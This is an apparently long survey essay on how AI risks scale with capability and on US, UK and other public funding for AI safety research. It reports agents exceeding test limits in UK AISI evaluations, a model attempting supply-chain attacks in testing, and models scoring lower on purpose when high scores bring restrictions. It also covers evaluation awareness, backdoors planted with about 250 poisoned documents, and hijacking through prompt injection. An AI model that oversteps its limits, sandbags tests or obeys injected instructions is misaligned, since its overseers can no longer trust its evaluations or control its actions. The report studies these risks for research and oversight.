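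It is less clear how much this has increased actual harm. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, and one AI developer reported that its models did 80–90% of the work in one intrusion. But the number of recorded attacks could also rise because defenders have got better at detecting them. Defenders can also use the same capability to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In a DARPA competition, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software.

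A model's propensity to overstep its limits matters as well as its capability, and if both rise together, their effects multiply. In July 2026, UK AISI declared a security incident and reviewed 122 of its evaluation runs. It found 19 cases, across ten runs, in which an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The models come from different companies with different training methods, so capability alone may not explain the gap. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra strayed outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated tests that the institute reported in September 2026. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes these tests.

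### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, had a typed conversation with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had voted on which issues to argue and had done about eight hours of paid research.

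| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

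In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21p, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

The last row of the table suggests that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say. The AI wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied to them.

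None of these experiments measure whether persuasion grows with capability, because they compare AI with people rather than with smaller models. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier study of 17 models in which each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.8 percentage points to persuasion. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the same line of research found persuasion depended mainly on how many facts the answers contained, and less on model scale.

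Limiting the AI to human speed and length made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Persuasion rises slowly with scale, by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, so a developer would have to cut that computation about 200-fold to get the same reduction. How people deploy a model can therefore matter more than their choice of model.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. That mostly reflects people's limited exposure to it, which could change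 faster than AI's capability does.

### Repeating training data and recognising tests

Larger models tend to reproduce more of their training data word for word. Nicholas Carlini and others found this in 2022 in a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters. They also found that text was more likely to reappear if the training data contained many copies of it. DARPA's warning about leaks relied on research of this kind. A larger model has more room to store rare passages, and storing them lowers its loss.

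Whether a model's leaks harm anyone depends on what the developer put in the training data. If a developer removes duplicates and private records, even a very large model has less to leak. Bengio and colleagues dropped privacy from the 2026 survey to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models, so they give little guidance on how the overall privacy risk has changed.

How a model's ability to recognize tests changes with its size is harder to determine. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability increases with size as a power law. The researchers studied 15 open models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They used probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was reading a test question or an ordinary request. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a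 random test question above a random ordinary request. Guessing scores 0.5, so they plotted how far each model's best probe was from 0.5.

That choice could exaggerate the trend. The best of several noisy probes will look better than it is, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Also, because a distance from 0.5 can't be negative, a probe that does worse than guessing is counted as if it did better than guessing.

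A later study, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), didn't find the power law. It covered 11 models in three families. In two of them, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's score either fluctuated or fell as models got larger. The location of the signal did change consistently in those two families, peaking in later layers in small models and earlier layers in large ones. The study also found that what a model represents internally doesn't always match how it behaves. A probe that detects a test therefore doesn't show that the model will act differently in one, so the first study's claim that its law can forecast deceptive behaviour is too strong.

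The trend is clearer among commercial models. Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real use. This could come from changes in post-training as easily as from size. This ability makes every other risk harder to measure.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

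In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and two universities tested whether attacking a larger model takes more poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. With 100, the attack didn't work. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. If the attack had depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest models as strongly.

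On this measure, vulnerability does not change with model size. The total risk may still rise, because the same 250 documents are harder to find in a larger training set. If documents average 1,000 tokens and a reviewer reads 10,000 of them at random, the reviewer has about a 19% chance of finding at least one poisoned document in the smallest model's training data and about a 1% chance in the largest's.

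Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model, which made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, though by different amounts in different runs. Nobody has shown how many of these backdoors would survive a company's full post-training.

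### Help for novices in a biology laboratory

Models already do very well on written biology tests. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Actual laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and manual skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps with the whole job. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus.

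Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

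The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one, given the size of the two groups and the comparison group's success rate of only 6.6%. AI would have had to roughly triple the completion rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect.

The trial also shows how a gain in one skill can make little difference to how many people complete a longer job. If AI helped only with growing cells, and by as much as the figures suggest, overall completion would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77. In the task that depended most on technical detail, the models often gave participants wrong information. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

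Bengio and colleagues cite another study in which AI helped substantially more than the internet alone with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies mostly found small or uncertain effects. Hong and colleagues tested a single generation of models, now more than a year old, so their result can't show a trend. To find out whether the help is growing, someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models and more participants. Such studies are slow and expensive, and researchers who run or publish them must also comply with security laws and weapons treaties.

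### Harms that shrink

Some harms come from a model's mistakes, and more capable models cause fewer of them per use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems became generally more reliable during 2025 and made up information less often. The systems still made mistakes on complex tasks, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

Larger models haven't always been more truthful. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly. By 2024 truthfulness scores were rising with general capability. Other tasks have shown a similar reversal. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, a 2022 paper, reexamined 11 tasks on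 which larger models had done worse. On six of them, performance recovered once the models were large enough. A trend measured on small models can therefore reverse in larger ones.

A harm that falls and then rises would be more worrying, because people would tend to relax as it fell. There is no well-documented case, but it could easily happen with agents. If a model fails at 1% of steps, about 18% of 20-step tasks will go wrong. If a better model fails at only 0.2% of steps, people may trust it with 500-step tasks without checking along the way, and about 63% of those will go wrong.

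### Do safety scores measure safety?

Rising scores on safety tests may come from greater general capability rather than from research that makes models safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety test results followed it. About half followed it closely, including those for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed sets of misleading inputs. Results on tests of bias, and of resistance to attackers who adapt to the model, were much less closely related to capability. More capable models were less safe on tests of flattery and of knowledge useful for weapons.

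If a safety test mostly measures capability, a company can raise its score just by training a bigger model. The obvious remedy is to compare models of equal capability. Suppose models at a certain level typically score 70 on a truthfulness test, and a new model at that level scores 72. Its developer can claim credit for only two points, even if the company's previous, weaker model scored 60.

The other ten points still matter to users, who benefit from a more truthful model whatever the cause. But it would be a mistake to credit them to safety research or to assume that all risks will fall in the same way. An average of many safety tests could rise because truthfulness has improved, even as the model gains knowledge useful for weapons, a risk that might matter far more.

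The correlations don't prove that capability causes the higher scores, because the companies that train the largest models may also spend the most on making them safe. *Safetywashing* also concludes that alignment theory, the abstract study of how an AI system could come to share human goals, is a counterproductive guide to research. That doesn't follow from the correlations, which cover tests that existed in 2024 and don't measure what theory might contribute.

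### How far do experts agree?

Despite the public argument about AI, contributors to the international survey agree that capabilities are improving quickly but unevenly, that tests before release don't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and that no current safeguard is reliable by itself.

Bengio and colleagues report wide disagreement about how growing capability affects risk. It is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. Some experts think amateurs would still struggle to make weapons because the materials are hard to get and the laboratory work is hard to do. Opinions on loss of control range from the view that it is implausible to the view that it could lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace this last dispute to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how they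 will be deployed, so better capability tests would settle only part of it.

The survey also predates Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its contributors' judgment that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control applies only to earlier models.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies have to decide what to release before these disputes are settled, so most of the leading ones use capability thresholds. A company specifies in advance a capability that would be dangerous and the safeguards it would require. It tests each new model, and if the model reaches the threshold, the company must put the safeguards in place before it continues work or sells the model. Researchers call this an if-then commitment. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

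OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had therefore significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber use, and it released the model on 3 September 2026. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version of the framework, a company that reaches this level should halt further development until its safeguards meet the required standard. OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards meet that standard.

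Companies can act on a risk threshold without being certain that a model has crossed it. In 2025, several added safeguards against biological misuse because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices, although no test had shown that it would. That is a sensible response to trials as inconclusive as the one by Hong and colleagues.

The approach has weaknesses. The thresholds mostly concern capability, so a rise in propensity or exposure can increase the risk without crossing any of them. Unlike rules for aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks rarely give a number for acceptable risk, and outsiders have few ways to check whether companies comply. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove many of the safeguards that the thresholds require.

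If cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months, a company that tests every six months has to allow for a 2.4-fold rise between tests. Some companies therefore set an early-warning level below the real threshold.

The most awkward problem with a threshold is that it attaches consequences to a model's score. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. If this put a model's score below the threshold, a company that relied on the score alone would leave out safeguards the model needed.

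## What research is the United States paying for?

The newest federal programme on how AI models work, AI Forge, is mostly about auditing them and protecting them from attack. The National Science Foundation has given fairly small sums to research on theories of how models learn, and NIST works on better ways to test models. Much more money goes to scientists who use AI to study something else, such as fusion or enzymes.

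### Where AI Forge came from

DARPA and the NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a partner. The programme carries out the AI Action Plan's instruction to start work on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA argues that the armed forces need AI that works in life-or-death situations, often faster than people can supervise, and that companies neglect the necessary research because it won't soon make them money.

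That argument is only partly convincing. Companies also lose customers when their agents misbehave, and Anthropic made the biggest recent advance in interpretability. The argument is stronger for problems that few commercial customers have, such as keeping an agent from carrying secrets between networks with different classification levels.

The agenda grew out of a workshop in January 2026, where DARPA brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's list of participants doesn't mention universities, although they will do the research. This may help to explain why the agenda covers problems that AI users have far more than puzzles in the science of learning.

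There are 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set and gathering evidence that they will stay there. DARPA plans to revise the whole list every six months.

### Four of the challenges

Many interpretability methods show only that some part of a model was active when it made a decision. DARPA wants to know which parts caused the decision, and how they will behave under stress. Suppose a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage sometimes mistakes buses for missile launchers, and a feature for "desert" is active in 90% of the mistakes. If most of the footage comes from deserts, the feature may be active in 90% of the correct answers too. To find out whether the feature contributes to the mistakes, researchers have to switch it off and run the same footage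 again. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the feature was contributing to most of the errors, and if the rate stays near 10%, it wasn't.

Researchers can already do experiments like this in the laboratory. The challenge is to make the results reliable enough for an operator to predict mistakes on untested footage. Of the 15 challenges, this one seems the most likely to produce fundamental knowledge, because a failed prediction about new cases can show that an explanation is wrong.

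The challenge on predictive evaluation starts from a complaint that today's fixed tests do not credibly predict how agents perform in use, partly because agents can learn that they are in a test. DARPA wants evaluators to disrupt the agent's surroundings on purpose, and to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. Deliberate disruption can help with rare failures because

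$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{condition}_i)\times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{condition}_i)$$

where the conditions cover every situation the agent might meet and do not overlap. Suppose a sensor cuts out on 1 mission in 1,000, the agent then fails 10% of the time, and it never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a tester who simply ran missions would need about 200,000 of them to see 20 failures. A tester who cuts the sensor every time needs about 200. The catch is that the tester has to know how often sensors cut out, and has to have thought of sensors in the first place. An agent might also take a sudden sensor failure as a sign that it is in a test.

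The challenge on compromised training data addresses backdoor attacks like the one Souly and colleagues carried out with planted documents. DARPA thinks that guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale data is probably impossible, so it asks for ways to limit how much any suspect data can affect a model, training methods that resist poisoning, and tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the documents that caused it.

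For image classifiers, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a way to limit the influence of poisoned data in 2020. They divided the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each, and let the models vote. A planted example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If an attacker plants m examples, each can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so the result is safe as long as

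$$\text{lead} > 2m$$

The leading answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, which would require at least 501 models. If developers split Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens between 501 models, each would get about 2.8 billion, far too few to train a good language model of Chinchilla's size. The guarantee is real but impractical at this scale, which illustrates why DARPA wants new methods.

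The last of the four is about benchmarks for robustness that a certification official could rely on. DARPA wants common categories of attack, common measures of how a system performs against attackers who adapt to it, and test results that others can reproduce. Developers can now report that a model resisted 99% of attacks without saying how hard the attackers tried. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A robustness score therefore means little without a stated limit on the attacker's time, knowledge and number of attempts.

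### Who runs the forum, and who gets the money?

In June DARPA said that a forum of universities, companies and government agencies would launch in the summer and that a nonprofit would administer it. The nonprofit appears to be Riverside Research. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the forum's online platform, the nonprofit publishes the calls for proposals and negotiates the contracts, while a Governing Council chooses the projects.

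In the first cycle, each project could receive up to $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, for 12 months of work. Projects get access to frontier models and computing power through the cloud, and applicants list what they need separately from the main budget. Computing has no fixed limit per project, so this access could be worth more to a university group than the cash.

Each university can submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a university with several interpretability groups has to choose between them. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and national laboratories can't take part. But teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, so researchers who weren't eligible could still use it.

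The forum has opened and DARPA's first cycle has closed, but it is not clear that any research has started. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA had received nearly 130 replies to its earlier request for information from universities, so "participating" probably means only that a university had expressed interest. GovSignals listed 13 government sponsors and no AI companies, although companies are supposed to be the forum's third group of members. As of autumn 2026, DARPA had apparently not announced any winners.

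By then the agenda had changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15, and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance. This covers how to verify scientific results from systems whose knowledge exceeds that of the people checking them, and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. Another new challenge is controlling AI systems that carry out research and development on their own.

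Revising the agenda often lets DARPA respond to new models, but it makes long-term research harder. A team with a 12-month award can expect the agenda to change about twice before it finishes, and cannot be sure its subject will still be on the list when it reapplies. A doctoral student who joined at the start would have most of a degree left when the funding ended.

### Does AI Forge ask how models learn?

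In its May 2023 plan, the National Science and Technology Council wanted a theory of what AI can and can't do in principle, and an account of the "emerging properties" of generative models. AI Forge's questions are much more specific, so someone could tell whether a team had answered them. That would be hard with the 2023 plan's goals. Both cover explaining outputs and resisting attack, but none of AI Forge's 15 challenges is about bias, which the council also wanted to reduce.

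Only three of the 15 are mainly about training, and they aim to stop a model from learning the wrong goal, absorbing planted data, or continuing to learn from a data stream that an enemy controls. None covers why training produces one ability and not another, which abilities the next model will have, or how risk changes as capability rises. Those questions make up most of the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them.

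Descriptions of AI Forge also focus on getting AI, or research on it, into use. DARPA hypothesises that the programme's research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the NSF's technology directorate, said it would advance AI capabilities for the benefit of national security. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems.

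DARPA (2026) described the work as "fundamental AI research" in its request to universities. In federal contracting, "fundamental research" usually means work whose results researchers can publish and share freely. Under the forum's instructions, for example, foreign applicants enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level of a meeting. A project can meet that definition without explaining how models learn.

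AI Forge is mostly about auditing and securing models, but some audits need a better explanation of how models learn. For example, nobody will be able to put a tight limit on the influence of a thousand suspect documents without knowing a good deal about how documents shape a model's behaviour. A team that took this challenge seriously might end up doing the science that the council asked for in 2023. The second cycle makes this less likely, because it drops the separate challenge on compromised training data and its titles put more emphasis on military missions.

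### Deep learning theory at the NSF

The NSF has paid more directly for research on how models learn. In 2020, it and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, set up two collaborations on the theory of deep learning, one led from the University of California, Berkeley, and the other from Johns Hopkins University. Each was to receive $10 million over five years.

One of the questions they took on was why large networks can fit random errors in their training data and still do well on new cases. Textbooks used to warn that such a model would predict badly. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin, all members of the Berkeley collaboration, set out an answer in *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021). In some simple models, the learned function splits into two parts:

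$$\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta$$

The first part is a simple function that makes the useful predictions. The second is "spiky", meaning it makes the combined function pass through the noisy training points but stays close to zero almost everywhere else.

To see how this is possible, suppose each example has 10,000 irrelevant features as well as the few that matter. The model can correct an error of 1 on a training example by storing a little of the correction in each irrelevant feature. As with the directions in superposition, random patterns of this length barely overlap, so the correction shifts the prediction for a new example by only about 0.01. The shifts from 100 training examples partly cancel and total about 0.1, so the variance they add to predictions for new examples is about 1% of the variance of the memorised noise. With only 200 irrelevant features, it would be roughly 50%. Memorising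 noise is therefore harmless only when the irrelevant features far outnumber the training examples.

This explains something that had puzzled statisticians, but the proofs mostly cover linear models and kernel methods, not networks that learn new features. The original grants were due to end in 2025. In 2024 the NSF opened another competition, Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence, with smaller grants. In October 2026 the University of California, Santa Barbara, announced a major grant for work on the same subject (Walker, 2026, *UCSB Team Wins Major Grant to Investigate Mathematical Foundations of AI*). The title alone doesn't show whether the NSF is the funder.

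### Safe learning and the AI institutes

The NSF's most direct investment in safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme opened in 2023 with help from the funder Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to explain how they would show, mathematically or experimentally, that a system would stay safe in unexpected situations. The NSF awarded the first grants, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. The last application deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has apparently not held another round.

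Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was among the first recipients. In *HaloScope* (2024), she and two colleagues tried to detect invented answers without paying people to label answers as true or false. They took a large number of a model's answers, found the directions along which its internal representations varied most, and treated the answers furthest out along these directions as probably false. A detector trained on these guesses did better than earlier label-free methods on the open models they tested. The method relies on false answers standing out from true ones inside the model, and nobody has a theory of when they will.

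The National AI Research Institutes are the largest of the three NSF efforts. In 2025 the NSF announced $100 million for five new and continuing institutes and the hub that coordinates them. The institutes' subjects range from discovering new materials to science education, so most of this research uses AI or studies how people work with it.

The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, an earlier institute led by the University of Texas at Austin, is closer to the question of how models learn. It started in 2020 with $20 million for five years. Its researchers took part in *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large experiment that kept the model and the training method fixed and changed only the training text. With the team's best filter for selecting text, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 64% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That was 6.6 points better than the previous best model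 trained on public data, and training took 40% less computation. The filter favoured text that resembled answers to instructions and popular explanations. The experiment showed that this kind of text helps a great deal, but it did not show what the model learned from it that it would have missed with other text.

The institutes programme still runs, and the NSF lists it among its main activities in AI. The NSF puts its spending in the field at "over $700 million each year", which covers fundamental research on AI, the use of AI in every other science, and studies of AI's effects on the economy and society. It doesn't break the figure down there, so it's unclear how much goes to research on how models learn.

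### Measurement at NIST

NIST's AI centre, which GovSignals now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, mostly tests models, but it also studies how to test them well. Its most useful experiment on testing methods dates from January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The institute studied hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

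In one simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. When testers designed attacks specifically for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% figure therefore reflected the limits of the benchmark's attacks more than the model's safety.

The testers also found that attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some of the attacker's goals must therefore have been much harder to reach than others, which the averages don't show. An official deciding whether to give an agent access to email needs to know which goals are easy to reach, because an agent tricked into running malicious code is a much more serious problem than one tricked into sending a harmless message.

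NIST has since begun to build a more permanent system for evaluation. In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data private should make it harder for developers to train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. But outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, so how far they can trust the results depends a good deal on how much NIST discloses about the questions.

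### Longer grants from the defence department

Apart from AI Forge and AI Quantified (DARPA's attempt to predict test results mathematically), the most relevant defence money comes through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), an older scheme for basic research in universities. Twenty teams will share $150 million in its 2026 round, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. The teams came from 451 initial applications, and their topics range from quantum optics to hypersonic flight.

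One of these grants funds work on the mathematics of AI. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes a five-year, $7.5 million project, led by Rutgers University, to combine machine learning with logical rules. Feizi, who helped invent the voting defence against poisoned data, is working out how such a system could find the concepts and rules it needs for a task, and how far it could compress them without losing anything important. The project mainly aims to design more dependable systems. It may not explain much about existing language models, which have no explicit set of rules to inspect.

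A MURI grant and an AI Forge project can both pay about $1.5 million a year, but MURI pays it for up to five years. MURI teams are usually larger, though, so the money is split among more people. Maryland's share of the Rutgers project, for example, is at most $1.4 million over five years, or $280,000 a year. Later payments depend on the team's progress and on funding from Congress. Still, a MURI team can choose a problem that will take three years to solve, which an AI Forge team probably can't do.

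IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started a programme on backdoors called TrojAI in 2019, before DARPA began AI Forge. NIST gave research teams large sets of trained models, some clean and some with a backdoor, and measured how well the teams could tell them apart. The test is useful because NIST knew which models had backdoors, which nobody knows for commercial models.

### Research that uses AI

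A total for "AI research" can be misleading because it may include programs like the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which the government set up in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery. The mission's first-year spending will reach $434 million across 297 grants, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a report by Science News. That is more than ten times the $40 million that the NSF and its private partners committed over several years to the two deep learning collaborations and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

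Hardly any of the Genesis money funds research into how AI works. According to the University of Minnesota's *Past External Funding Opportunities*, the call for proposals had nine topic areas, including nuclear fusion, critical materials and biotechnology, but AI itself was not one of them. The largest recent awards, $159 million for 12 three-year projects, have similar aims. ExecutiveGov reports that one team will model a fusion device, another will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and a third will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for crop research.

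A simple test is to ask what the final paper will be about. If a team uses a model to design an enzyme that works, the team has learned something about enzymes and doesn't need to know how the model designed it. A paper on AI would have to explain why the model succeeded with that enzyme, or predict which enzymes it will get wrong. Some projects could produce both kinds of paper. For example, Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and verify software for supercomputers, and better ways to verify AI-written code would be useful far beyond physics.

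Funding for the use of AI can also help researchers study how it learns. In 2025 the NSF put $75 million, and the chip company Nvidia $77 million, into a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will build fully open models for scientists. The project is meant to speed up work in fields like biology and materials science. But the institute has published the training data and intermediate checkpoints of its earlier OLMo language models, which researchers need in order to trace an ability back to its origin in training. If it does the same for the new models, the project could do more for the science of learning than most grants with "foundations" in their titles.

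## What research are other governments paying for?

The best-documented public programme outside the United States is the United Kingdom's Alignment Project, which in February 2026 announced grants for 60 projects from a £27 million fund. The government promised a second round for that summer but apparently never opened it. Only some of the projects study how models learn. China's national science foundation has asked that question more directly, while Canada and the European Union support some work on it through small grants and broader programmes.

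### The Alignment Project

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund for this research on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

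The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gave priority to two questions. The first was how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, which is close to the control challenges in AI Forge, the newer US programme. The second was how to design systems that don't try. This second question leads to the study of learning, because a model picks up its tendencies in training. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists learning theory and interpretability among the subjects the fund would support.

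The call drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries in six weeks. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote that about 100 were very promising and that funding them would take another £13–17 million. In February 2026 the institute announced £12 million in new funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It funded 60 projects in eight countries from a shortlist of 101 proposals, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

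The other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Microsoft, Anthropic, and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the total and has a stake in what researchers find out about its products. It said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

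Another potential conflict of interest involved Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the grants. He may not have had a say in the award, since expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals.

### Which projects ask how models learn?

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University want to make it easier to predict where training will end up. Developers normally move a model's parameters downhill in small steps, and it is hard to say in advance which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca's alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, treats the parameters as the position of a particle that moves without friction. A simple scheme of this kind keeps the following quantity constant:

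$$H = F(\theta)^{a}\,|p|^2$$

F is the height of the loss above a chosen floor, p is the particle's momentum, and a is a positive number that the researcher sets. The particle slows down where the loss is low, so it spends more time there. If it explores widely enough, the probability of finding it near a particular setting of the parameters is

$$P(\theta)\propto F(\theta)^{-ad/2}$$

where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and a = 1, halving F makes a setting 32 times as likely.

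When two solutions have the same loss, training is more likely to find the one that takes up more of the parameter space. According to singular learning theory, that is usually the simpler one. But the simplest way to score well in training may not be the best-behaved, so Silverstein and Ganguli will study whether they can steer training towards more complex, aligned solutions.

The formula may not hold for large models, because a training run with billions of parameters covers only a tiny part of the space. Attention heads cause another difficulty. A head compares two lists of numbers, and rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result, so many different settings do exactly the same thing. In mechanics, a symmetry like this comes with a conserved quantity that limits where the particle can move, just as conservation of angular momentum keeps a planet's orbit in one plane.

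The project will test a change to the attention blocks, presumably one that breaks this symmetry. A related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, came out in January 2026, before the fund announced its awards. It credits other funders, so it is better to treat it as background to the project than as a result of it.

A project in Germany covers models that recognise when they are being tested. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) lists training dynamics among its subjects and promises to publish recipes for "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Researchers who train a model to recognise tests can check whether their detection methods find that ability.

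LawZero is changing the data its model learns from. Its planned system, Scientist AI, will track where web text came from and how trustworthy it is. An ordinary language model learns popular misconceptions along with facts. If the training data record who made a claim, the model can learn that people say it without treating it as true. One part of the system will propose hypotheses and another will check them.

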